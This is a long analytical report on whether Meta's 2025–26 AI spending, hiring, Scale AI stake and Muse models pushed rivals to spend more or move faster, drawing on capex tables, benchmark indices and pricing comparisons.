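Judging by its staff numbers, Scale appears to have shrunk once and then held steady. Whether its revenue recovered depends on which starting figure is used. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* estimates that Scale was earning revenue at a rate of $1.5 billion a year by the end of 2024. Such a rate projects recent sales over a year, so it can be well above actual revenue in a fast-growing company. Revenue of $1 billion would be 15% above $870 million but a third below $1.5 billion. Scale also set the $1 billion target itself, and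 some of the money comes from Meta, which agreed to buy more from Scale as part of the deal.

Scale now sells more to ordinary companies and governments. Its CEO, Francis deSouza, was previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud. In *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, Dina (2026) expects Scale's applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months. The clients listed in Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) are the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, the Pentagon and Meta, the only AI developer among them. In December 2026 Scale laid off dozens of people from the team that serves frontier labs, but said it was still investing in that work.

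### Which suppliers gained

Scale's competitors welcomed the deal. Garrett Lord, who runs Handshake, a company with a network of academic experts, told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight". Jonathan Siddharth of Turing called neutrality "essential" for a supplier. Manu Sharma of Labelbox expected customers leaving Scale to bring in "hundreds of millions" of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year.

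These were sales pitches as much as forecasts, and Sharma's looks too high. If Google spread its planned $200 million evenly over 2025, only about $100 million remained by late June, and several suppliers were competing for it. To meet Sharma's forecast, Labelbox would have needed all of that money and at least the same amount from other customers.

The evidence is stronger that Mercor, which finds experts to train and test models, gained from OpenAI's departure. A person familiar with the matter told Metz that OpenAI had come to rely on Mercor more. But OpenAI was moving towards such suppliers before Meta's deal. Surge AI was already bigger than Scale, and by the start of July 2025 it was looking to raise up to $1 billion. Meta's deal gave investors a new reason to back Surge, though a business that size could have raised money anyway.

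Scale's competitors were also gaining because the work was changing. Labs needed fewer people to label images and more specialists to write and mark difficult problems, which helped companies built around experts regardless of who owned Scale. Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus* argues that suppliers do similar work, so once Meta had bought in, looking independent became the fastest way to win a lab's budget. Both explanations fit the evidence, but outsiders can't tell how much of the growth each accounts for without seeing the suppliers' accounts.

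Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that many labs wanted to employ their own data labellers to keep their information secure. Mercor sells software for recruiting them, so he had an interest in making this claim.

### Whether rivals lost time, quality or money

Changing suppliers takes some effort even when the contract is easy to leave. The new company has to find people with the right skills, teach them the lab's marking rules and check that their ratings agree with those of the lab's own experts. In a hypothetical case, a lab gets a fifth of its human-made data from Scale, and a replacement needs six weeks before it can deliver anything. The lab loses a little over one week's worth of its total supply, and it can reduce the damage further by giving its most urgent orders to suppliers it already uses. A lab with several suppliers would therefore not lose six weeks on its next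 model.

The labs were in roughly that position. Google had been adding suppliers for more than a year, Friar described Scale as one of many that OpenAI used, and Reuters' sources said the contracts allowed a quick exit. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Neither company has publicly blamed the switch for a delay or a weaker model. They might not admit it, so the switch could have delayed particular projects by a few weeks, most likely at Google. No one has published a comparison of data quality before and after the switch.

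Prices are just as hard to check, because the contracts are private. A sudden rush to a few trusted suppliers could have let them charge more for a while. But the contractors Scale let go could do the same work for its competitors, which would have held prices down. Even if Google had to pay 25% more for the whole $200 million of work, the extra $50 million would be tiny compared with the tens of billions of dollars it spends each year on AI infrastructure.

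The main effect was therefore that Meta's rivals moved business from Scale to its competitors. This may have slowed some of the rivals' projects slightly, and there is no sign that it sped up any frontier model. Meta bore part of the cost, since it had just paid $14.3 billion for almost half of Scale.

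## Whether Meta's spending led rivals to spend more on data centres

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Amazon all raised their data-centre budgets after Meta's push began in June 2025, but they had already been raising them, and each spends more than Meta. Their executives mostly attributed the increases to demand from cloud customers that they could not yet meet. Meta probably made chips and power a little scarcer, and may have added to rivals' fear of falling behind, but each of the large increases can be explained without Meta's influence.

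### Plans and spending since January 2025

The table shows the capital expenditure (capex) that each company planned or reported at the time. The last column covers only 2025.

| Announced | Meta | Alphabet | Microsoft | Amazon | AI labs' large commitments in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Feb 2025 | $60–65bn for 2025 | $75bn for 2025 | $80bn on AI data centres in the year to June 2025 | About $100bn for 2025 | OpenAI: Stargate, $500bn over four years |
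| Apr–May 2025 | $64–72bn for 2025 | $75bn, unchanged | $21.4bn spent in the quarter | $24.3bn spent in the quarter | – |
| Jul–Aug 2025 | $66–72bn for 2025 | $85bn for 2025 | $24.2bn spent in the quarter | About $118bn for 2025 | OpenAI: 4.5 gigawatts more with Oracle; xAI: $10bn raised, partly for a data centre |
| Oct–Nov 2025 | $70–72bn for 2025 | $91–93bn for 2025 | $34.9bn spent in the quarter | About $125bn for 2025 | OpenAI: $250bn of Microsoft cloud services; Anthropic: up to a million Google chips, and $50bn of data centres |
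| Jan–Feb 2026 | $72.2bn spent in 2025; $115–135bn for 2026 | $91.4bn spent in 2025; $175–185bn for 2026 | About $118bn spent in 2025 | About $132bn spent in 2025; about $200bn for 2026 | |
| Latest, to Oct 2026 | $34.9bn spent in the quarter; $135–145bn for 2026 | $51.4bn spent in the quarter; $195–205bn for 2026 | $45.2bn spent in the quarter; about $170bn for 2026 | $54.2bn spent in April–June; over $200bn for 2026 | |

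Meta last changed its spending forecast on 21 October 2026, when it raised the bottom of its range from $130 billion to $135 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Alphabet spent $132 billion in nine months and needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter to meet its plan, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Its latest range is therefore $195 billion to $205 billion. Microsoft's forecast comes from 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, and Amazon's spending for April to June from S&P Global (2026).

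The companies do not all count the same things as capex. Meta includes the principal it repays on finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Amazon's total also includes spending on warehouses, robots and satellites. In July 2026 Microsoft began assuming that its data centres would last 25 years instead of 15. Under accounting rules, that change moves many of its future leases out of capex, so its 2026 forecast fell to about $175 billion even though it had not cut its building plans.

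### Meta's share of the growth

Meta's spending adds to the industry's total even if it doesn't influence other companies. The next table shows capex in billions of dollars. Where a company gives a range, the table uses the midpoint of its latest forecast. For Amazon, it uses the $200 billion forecast from February.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 140 |
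| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 200 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Total | 251 | 413 | 710 |
| Growth on the year before | | 162 | 297 |
| Meta's part of that growth | | 33 (20%) | 68 (23%) |

Meta's share for 2026 is slightly too high because Amazon has raised its forecast since February. Counting more companies also lowers it. Melissa Otto of S&P Global, whom Gerut cites, expects spending on technology infrastructure to grow from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026. Meta would account for about 18% of that growth.

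Meta's push accounts for only part of these shares. It added almost nothing to the 2025 figure, which Meta had already planned that spring. How much it added in 2026 is unknown. If it caused half of Meta's spending growth, it directly added $34 billion, or 11% of the four companies' growth.

The other three companies' combined capex grew by about two-thirds in 2024 and 61% in 2025, and should grow by 67% in 2026, so the growth rate did not jump after Meta's push. Meta may still have helped to sustain that growth, which usually slows as the sums get larger. A small influence would also be impossible to detect. If the push caused 5% of the three companies' growth in 2026, that would be about $11 billion, less than the $20 billion by which Alphabet alone raised its forecast during the year.

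### How one company's spending could change another's

Fear that Meta's larger data centres would produce better models could have led rivals to spend more, but they were already building on the scale Meta planned. In July 2025, Zuckerberg announced a data centre called Prometheus, with more than one gigawatt of power, for 2026, and a larger one, Hyperion, that could grow to five gigawatts. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Amazon added more than 3.8 gigawatts in the 12 months to October 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings*.

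Scarcity can also push budgets up. If chips take 18 months to arrive instead of 12, a company has to order earlier, and it may order extra in case a supplier delivers late. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, held in February 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai described longer waits in the supply chain and expected to be short of computing power all year. Meta's orders added to these waits, as did other companies' orders. Electricity is scarce as well. Alphabet bought Intersect, which develops power plants and data-centre sites, and the purchase added $5 billion to its April spending forecast.

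Higher prices can raise capex without adding computing power. Suppose a company plans to buy 100,000 servers at $300,000 each, for $30 billion, and the price rises by 10%. If it still buys them all, it spends $3 billion more for the same computing power. If it keeps to its budget, it gets only about 91,000 servers. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, mentioned component prices when she reported the company's $41 billion of capex for April to June 2026, and 陆 reports that memory and storage also cost Microsoft more in the following quarter. Some of the growth in the tables therefore added no computing power, and Meta's demand may have contributed to the higher prices.

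During a chip shortage, Meta's purchases may not count as acceleration either, because other companies would have bought the same chips. Suppose factories can make 10 million AI chips in a year and customers want 12 million, including 2 million for Meta. If Meta wanted only 1 million, total demand would still be 11 million, so the factories would sell all 10 million and the chips Meta didn't buy would go to others. Alphabet and Microsoft both had more demand than they could serve in 2026, so the real market probably worked much like this. Over several years, though, manufacturers respond to strong orders by building more factories, and Meta's demand then does add to the world's computing power.

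Google's frontier research would be among the last things affected by such a shortage. In July 2026 Alphabet's managers told analysts that the company allocates its own chips to frontier AI first, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Google's cloud customers, some of which are frontier labs, have to wait longer. A chip that goes to Meta's advertising system instead of to one of those labs would slow frontier AI slightly.

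Investors' reactions show little sign that Meta also made them more willing to accept enormous budgets elsewhere. Meta's own shares fell after it reported its plans in October 2025, as Newsday noted, although they rose by more than 5% after its results a year later. Alphabet's shares then dropped almost 13% in a day, erasing more than $500 billion in value, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). Disappointing advertising revenue contributed to that fall, but investors clearly weren't treating Alphabet's spending as normal just because Meta was spending heavily too.

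### When and why rivals raised their budgets

The timing of Alphabet's July 2025 increase makes it look the most like a response to Meta. Alphabet raised its planned spending for the year from $75 billion to $85 billion nearly six weeks after the Scale deal and nine days after Zuckerberg announced Prometheus. Its executives attributed the increase to growing demand for cloud services, and Google Cloud's orders support that explanation. By the end of September, Google Cloud had $155 billion of contracted work still to deliver, 46% more than three months earlier, according to Moomoo's summary of the October results. The $10 billion increase is small enough that Meta could have influenced part of it, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

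In October, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft raised their figures again at almost the same time. Alphabet added $6 billion to $8 billion to its plan for 2025, and Amazon added $7 billion. Microsoft had spent $34.9 billion in the quarter, compared with the $30 billion it had predicted, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all reported on 29 October, so none of them could have been responding to what the others announced that day. Meta had also given its rivals little new to respond to on 2025 spending, since the top of its range had been $72 billion since April. Also on 29 October, Meta said its spending would grow by notably more in 2026, and Alphabet warned of a large increase of its own.

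Alphabet and Amazon announced by far the biggest spending increases in early February 2026, about a week after Meta forecast that it would spend $115 billion to $135 billion that year. Alphabet planned to go from $91.4 billion to about $180 billion, and Amazon from about $132 billion to $200 billion. Alphabet would not have planned $89 billion of extra building in a week, and it had already warned of the increase in October. Alphabet's increase was also much larger than the roughly $53 billion that Meta was planning to add at the time, and it would not have needed to spend nearly so much just to keep pace with Meta.

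Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, gave four reasons for that budget: frontier models at Google DeepMind, better services for users and advertisers, cloud demand, and the company's other ventures. The first reason could reflect competition with other labs, but she did not name Meta. Google had stronger rivals than Meta, which would not release its first reasoning model until April. Andy Jassy of Amazon cited demand for existing services and opportunities in AI, chips, robotics and satellites.

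The cloud orders would have required a lot of building even without Meta. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* in April, Ashkenazi put Google Cloud's undelivered orders at $462 billion, up from $240 billion three months earlier, and expected just over half to become revenue within two years. That is more than $115 billion a year, compared with the $80 billion a year ($20 billion a quarter) that the whole cloud business was then earning. Some of the orders were for chips that customers would install in their own buildings, but most were ordinary cloud contracts. Pichai said Google Cloud would already have earned more with more capacity.

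Those customers then paid for what Google built. Its cloud revenue grew by 82% in the next quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) and by 103% the quarter after. Growth like that gives a company good reason to keep building data centres regardless of what Meta does.

Executives have an incentive to attribute their spending to customer demand, because investors prefer that to spending driven by fear of rivals. Customer demand can also come from fear of rivals. If OpenAI rents more computers because it is worried about a competitor, Microsoft still records the order as customer demand. Microsoft's contracted future revenue grew by 84% in the year to June 2026, to $678 billion, but by only 25% excluding OpenAI. In 2025, however, OpenAI had more reason to worry about Google and Anthropic than about Meta.

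OpenAI's data centre expansion was probably under way before Meta made offers to its staff, and ChatGPT's growth is enough to explain it. In July 2025, soon after Meta started hiring from OpenAI, OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop another 4.5 gigawatts for Stargate, the project OpenAI had announced in January. But Chen had already mentioned in the June memo that many more supercomputers were due that year. Anthropic's commitments came later in the year and also followed rapid growth in customers. xAI was already running a very large data centre in Memphis in 2024.

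Microsoft's latest figures give little sign that it is trying to outspend Meta. It spent $45.2 billion from July to September 2026, after forecasting more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). It also lowered its forecast for the year slightly, to about $170 billion. However, late deliveries could explain both, and Microsoft expected to spend over $50 billion in the next quarter.

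### Overspending or being late

In September 2025 Zuckerberg said on the *Access* podcast that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. In October he told investors that Meta should build capacity early to be ready for "the most optimistic cases", as HackerNoon quotes him. If very powerful AI took longer to arrive, Meta could use the computers to improve its existing products, or pause building until it needed more.

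This argument appeals to Meta in particular because its advertising business could use most of the extra data centres if demand for advanced AI came late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the data centres cost $20 billion. If demand comes late, Meta wastes only $5 billion. If demand comes early and Meta hasn't built them, it misses $45 billion of profit. If *p* is the probability that demand comes early, building is worthwhile when 45*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 10%. A start-up with no other use for the computers would waste the full $20 billion, so for it *p* would have to be above about 31%.

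One company's building can also give others more reason to build. If Google builds early and Meta doesn't, Meta's customers may go to Google, so Meta has more to lose by building late. Meta's building has the same effect on Google. Each company can then act sensibly while together they build more than any of them would have chosen alone.

Google was already making this argument before Meta's push, though. Pichai told investors in July 2024, almost a year before the Scale deal, that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Zuckerberg could at most have reinforced what Google already believed by repeating it.

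Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was more cautious in October 2025. Microsoft had turned down some requests for computing power, and he said he felt better about each refusal the day after, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. He wanted to keep capacity for Microsoft's own research and avoid filling it with the wrong business. Microsoft was still competing, and had just spent almost $5 billion more than it had forecast, but it didn't accept that any amount of building was better than being late.

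Pausing may also be harder than Zuckerberg suggested. Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some of which run past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). In a single quarter, its capex exceeded its operating cash flow by 21%, and it borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. Meta also spent $2.1 billion more than it earned that quarter, and planned to move money from its virtual-reality division to AI. That transfer would bring money into AI from outside, unlike buying a chip that another lab would have bought anyway.

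### Meta's advertising and its rented computers

Much of what Meta builds supports the AI that chooses which posts and advertisements people see, rather than frontier models. According to Morningstar's *Meta Earnings*, Meta's managers credit these systems with keeping users on its apps longer and earning more from them. Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst quoted by Newsday, took Meta's 26% revenue growth as a sign that this was working. Meta doesn't publish how much of its capex serves advertising and how much serves Muse. If half served advertising, about $70 billion of the 2026 budget would go to frontier models and other new AI work, well below what the headline figure suggests to a rival.

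Meta can change that division by moving many of its chips from advertising to model training if it decides that a new model matters more, so a rival can't safely ignore the advertising half. A rival also can't easily tell which half is growing.

Meta's capex leaves out the computers it rents. Meta listed payments to outside cloud companies among the infrastructure costs that would drive most of its expense growth in 2026. In August 2025 it reportedly agreed to rent more than $10 billion of computing from Google over six years. Google has to buy or build the machines, so their cost appears in Alphabet's capex, while Meta records only the rent.

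This is the most direct way Meta's needs led a rival to build, and it does not depend on fear of competition from Meta. It is also small, since Meta would pay Google $10 billion over six years, or about $1.7 billion a year, which is less than 2% of Alphabet's capex in 2025.

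## Whether Meta's new models put pressure on the leaders

Meta's hiring and spending could affect competition most directly by producing models that rivals had to respond to. For almost ten months, Meta released no new flagship model. MSL's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Meta then improved its models quickly and came close to the best ones that autumn. But no public evidence links a model release or price cut at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to a Muse model.

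### The Muse models and their rankings

The table uses Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests. The firm changed those tests repeatedly in 2026, so each score is comparable only with the best model's score in the same row. Prices are for a million input tokens and a million output tokens. An API lets developers build a model into their own software. Muse Code is Meta's coding tool.

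| Model | Released in 2026 | Who could use it | Price (input / output) | Meta's score | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Anyone, in Meta's AI app and website | Free | 52 | Three models ahead |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Developers too, through a paid API | $1.25 / $4.25 | 51 | 60 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | As above | $1.25 / $4.25 | 54 | 61 |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Anyone (open weights) | Free to download | 6 | 58 |
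| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Developers and Muse Code users | $1.25 / $4.25 | 61 | 66 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Muse Code subscribers | Subscription | 56 | 58 |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Developers and Muse Code users | $4 / $20 | 44 | 58 |
| Muse Ember | 9 November | Developers and Muse Code users | $0.10 / $0.50 | 36 | 58 |

The rows for Glimmer, Wonder and Ember use the version of the index that Artificial Analysis introduced on 27 October, when the best model scored 58.

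Summaries disagree about when Meta released Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) covered the launch on 8 April, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the same date. Tech Jack Solutions' *Meta's Muse Spark Scores 154 on Epoch AI's Index* gives 14 April, and other summaries give July, probably because version 1.1 came out then.

Muse Spark came fourth on the index, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta's earlier Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18, and Artificial Analysis concluded that Meta had more or less closed the gap in one release. Meta admitted that Muse Spark was weaker at coding and at long unsupervised tasks. It was Meta's first leading model without open weights. People could use it for free, but only selected partners could build on it, so at first it did not compete for the developers who pay OpenAI and Anthropic.

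Meta then released three updates in five months. The last, described in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6 and scored five points below Claude Fable 5.1. A stronger setting, which Meta offered only to partners, scored one point higher.

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer, and its natural competitors are other small open models such as Google's Gemma. It would not force a frontier lab to speed up work on a flagship model. The Muse agent, which Meta launched in the United States on 8 September, is an app, so it has no score of its own. It matters more for Meta's reach than for its technical standing.

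Muse Wonder is the first model that Meta calls frontier-class. Meta trained it at Prometheus, its gigawatt data centre, so it is also the first clear product of the building programme. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that the more capable version, Wonder Full, tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at launch and beat GPT-6 Astra by three points. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better.

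### Months behind the best model

Epoch AI, a research group, measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines results from many tests and estimates how hard each test is, so it can place models released years apart on one scale. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A ten-point gain should mean about the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

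The ECI can also measure Meta's gap in time, by when another lab first reached the same score. Epoch AI gives Muse Spark 152.6 points. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so Meta was nearly five months behind. GPT-5.4 Pro, the best model when Muse Spark came out, had 158.6.

Muse Spark 1.1 scored 154.3 in July, a level OpenAI had passed almost seven months earlier with GPT-5.2 Pro. Meta's model had improved by less than two points in three months, while the best score had risen by about four. Llama 4 Maverick was also almost seven months behind when it came out, but its gap was almost 12 points, compared with about eight for Muse Spark 1.1. By this measure, Meta caught up in April 2026 and then slipped back, a weaker record than the launch rankings suggest. The estimates are rough, though. Epoch's margin of error for Muse Spark runs from 150.7 to 156.6, and an error of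 three points would change the estimated lag by two or three months.

### Meta's position in December 2026

Meta looked much weaker once Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its index in October, two weeks after Muse Wonder's launch. Wonder Full had been two points behind the leader on the old version. On the new one, Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places with scores of up to 58, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Wonder Full therefore scored no more than 50, at least eight points behind the leader.

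The tests changed during those two weeks while the models stayed the same. The new version gives more weight to difficult coding and scientific work, and 60% of it uses tests whose questions or answers are private. A lab can't tune its model to questions it has never seen, so Meta's earlier scores may have benefited from familiar tests. Or its models may be worse at the kind of work the new tests cover. Wonder Full still came first on one of the nine tests, which involves reading long documents.

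Meta anticipated the suspicion that it had tuned its models for particular tasks, so its *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares results on tasks the company had targeted in training with results on tasks it had not. Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the pattern for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. This is evidence of progress within Meta, but it does not compare Meta with its rivals.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place on 28 October, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place on 17 November. Meta's newest release, Muse Ember, is a cheap model that isn't meant to compete for the lead. As of December 2026, Meta is therefore behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Muse Wonder, the strongest model Meta sells through its API, also scores two points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Meta is close enough to the frontier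 that its next model could worry the leaders, but it has not yet held the lead.

### What prompted OpenAI's "code red"

OpenAI's response to Google in December 2025 is a useful comparison because OpenAI gave its reason at the time. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and it beat OpenAI's best model on many public tests. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, which The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported. He told employees to focus on improving ChatGPT, and postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Google was also gaining users, and had reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app that autumn, up from 450 million in the summer.

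OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 on the ECI, compared with 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, ending Google's lead after 23 days.

Meta's models can't have contributed much to OpenAI's alarm in December, which was a reaction to a competitor's better product. Meta's best model on the market was still Llama 4 Maverick, which was 20 points below Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out more than a year apart. OpenAI had reacted to Meta's hiring in June, when Chen wrote to staff about pay and stolen colleagues.

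Even this well-documented reaction may not have sped up progress at the frontier by much. Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that the extra resources had helped with GPT-5.2 but that the model had been in development for many months. Three weeks is too short to train a new flagship model, though a company might save a few weeks by moving engineers from advertising to its chatbot, finishing testing sooner or bringing a launch forward. If Meta had released a model as strong as Gemini 3 that November, the immediate effect would probably have been about the same size.

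No comparable memo about a Muse model has become public. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, the same day as Muse Spark 1.1, but there is no evidence that it changed its launch date in response to Meta. OpenAI must have trained GPT-5.6 well before then, so it could have moved the launch by a few days at most. It also had little reason to hurry, because GPT-5.6 was eight points ahead of Meta's model.

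### Anthropic and the Chinese labs

Meta's rivals faced stronger competitors than Meta throughout this period. Eight models set a new record on the ECI between August 2025 and June 2026, and none of them were Meta's. OpenAI made six, Google made Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic made Claude Fable 5, which took the lead in June.

Anthropic was also winning customers. It said in September 2025 that its annualised revenue had risen from about $1 billion in January to more than $5 billion in August, much of it from companies that use Claude to write software. This was before Meta had anything comparable to sell. OpenAI wanted the same customers and would have had to improve its coding models whether or not Meta rebuilt its AI division.

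Chinese labs put pressure on the leaders differently, because many of them publish their models' weights. Any hosting company can then run those models and compete on price, so the American labs can't charge much more for a model that is only slightly better. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI, three points more than Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released a week earlier. By the end of that month DeepSeek's V4 Flash had matched Meta's model almost exactly.

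Meta made a crowded field slightly more crowded. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counts six labs, including Meta, with a model scoring above 50 that July, up from two in early June. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51, while Anthropic's best model scored 60, OpenAI's 59 and Moonshot's 57. An OpenAI executive deciding how fast to move would have looked first at Anthropic and Moonshot.

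This pressure from others, at least from open models, weakened somewhat in the autumn. On the new version of the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader, and the best models with weights already available for download were 26 points behind. But Google and Anthropic were still competing with OpenAI for first place, and in late October the top three models were within three points of one another.

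### Pressure through low prices

A company without the best model can still hurt its rivals by selling a good enough one for less. Customers may leave, forcing the rivals to cut prices or offer something better. Zuckerberg described this strategy when Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, saying that Meta wanted to offer strong models "at very low cost" (Fortune, 2026).

Meta's new models put pressure on the leaders for a while. Running one of the index's tasks on Muse Spark 1.1 cost $0.26. Among models that scored at least as well, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was cheaper, at $0.21, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. In September, a task cost $0.55 on Muse Spark 1.3 and $0.95 on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same score. A company running a million such tasks a month would save $400,000 monthly by switching from Sol to Muse Spark 1.3.

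Meta's own contribution, though, depends on what customers could have bought if Muse Spark 1.3 had not existed. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored two points lower and cost $0.58 per task. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, scored one point lower and cost $0.68. Without Meta, a customer willing to accept Gemini's slightly weaker performance would have paid only three cents more per task, and OpenAI would have faced nearly the same pressure on its prices.

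Meta gave up this advantage at the top of its range in October. Muse Wonder costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to SnipVote's *Meta releases its first frontier model, Muse Wonder* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Meta was following Anthropic, which already charged the same prices for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks earlier (Blake, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58*). Because Muse Wonder also uses many tokens, an index task costs $6.95, compared with $1.27 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores 11 points higher. Competitors therefore don't have to lower their prices in response to Muse Wonder.

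Muse Ember, the cheap model from November, is a more serious competitor. According to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), it matches Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task ($0.14 compared with $0.41). The two models have the same list prices for input and output, but Ember needs far fewer output tokens and has a lower price for input it has already processed.

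Anthropic had cut the price of its small model before Ember appeared. Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens in October 2025, ten times as much as Haiku 5.5 a year later. This is the price cut most likely to reflect pressure from Meta, since Muse Spark was already on sale by then. Meta may have had a small part in it, though public information doesn't show how small. There were other reasons to cut prices. OpenAI's Luna was cheaper per task than Muse Spark 1.1 in July, Chinese open models were competing for the same customers, and better software and chips were making every model cheaper to run.

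### Pressure through Meta's apps

Meta's other advantage is that billions of people already use its apps. Muse Spark was free from the start, and Meta planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses, according to *Life After Llama*. Someone who can ask a question inside WhatsApp may not bother to open ChatGPT. OpenAI could lose a subscriber or a chance to show an ad, even if ChatGPT would have given a better answer.

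If one million people canceled a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription because Meta's assistant is free, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year, a little under 2% of its 2025 revenue. Ten million cancellations would cost it ten times as much, which would be a serious loss. OpenAI might respond by releasing a better model sooner, but it would also have less money to train one, so losing revenue would not necessarily speed up the race.

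The Muse agent attracted early interest, but it was modest by the standards of Meta's apps. It became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and people downloaded it more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks, according to figures Witman cites. By comparison, OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Downloads also overstate regular use, because many people try a new app only once. Probably many more people encounter Meta's AI inside WhatsApp or Instagram, but Meta's total reach doesn't show how many people have switched from a competitor.

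Meta's control of WhatsApp forced one product change on OpenAI. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to exclude general-purpose chatbots, and OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would leave the service on 15 January 2026. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there. The European Commission opened a competition investigation into the policy in December. This is the clearest case of Meta affecting a rival's product, but it had nothing to do with the quality of Meta's models. Losing a way to reach users gave OpenAI no particular reason to train its next model faster.

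### Progress before and after June 2025

If Meta's push sped up the whole frontier, the best available models should have started improving faster at some point after June 2025. The table compares the best models' ECI scores at the start and end of two periods, the nine months before the push and the year after it.

| | Before the push | After the push began |
|---|---:|---:|
| First model | o1-mini, 12 September 2024 (136.6) | o3-pro, 10 June 2025 (147.5) |
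| Last model | o3-pro, 10 June 2025 (147.5) | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 (162.5) |
| Gain in points | 10.9 | 15.0 |
| Length in days | 271 | 364 |
| Points per year | 14.6 | 15.0 |

The rate of frontier progress barely changed. Even if the small difference were real, it would have put the frontier about nine days ahead of the old trend in June 2026. The margin of error for Claude Fable 5 alone is about three points either way, or more than two months of progress.

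A comparison like this depends heavily on which models it starts and ends with. If the earlier period began with o1 in December 2024 instead of o1-mini in September, the rate before Meta's push would be only 10 points a year, and progress in the year afterwards would look about 50% faster. Epoch's own analysis is less sensitive to that choice because it fits a line through every model that set a record. It shows steady growth of 14 points a year from September 2024, with no change of pace in the summer of 2025.

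AI progress accelerated before Meta's superintelligence push. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability. Progress had clearly sped up on three of them, where the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. The speed-up coincided with their arrival in 2024, when Meta was still working on Llama. Another Epoch AI analysis dates it to April of that year. The three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, so progress in other areas may have been different.

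The steady trend rules out a very large effect from Meta in that first year, but not a small one. Suppose Meta's push brought the frontier forward by one month over the year, so that labs made 13 months of progress in 12. The rate would rise from 15 points a year to about 16.3, a difference of less than half the margin of error for a single model. Progress might also have slowed without Meta, for example because each gain from reasoning models was harder to find than the last. In that case, Meta could have sped up progress even though the trend stayed steady.

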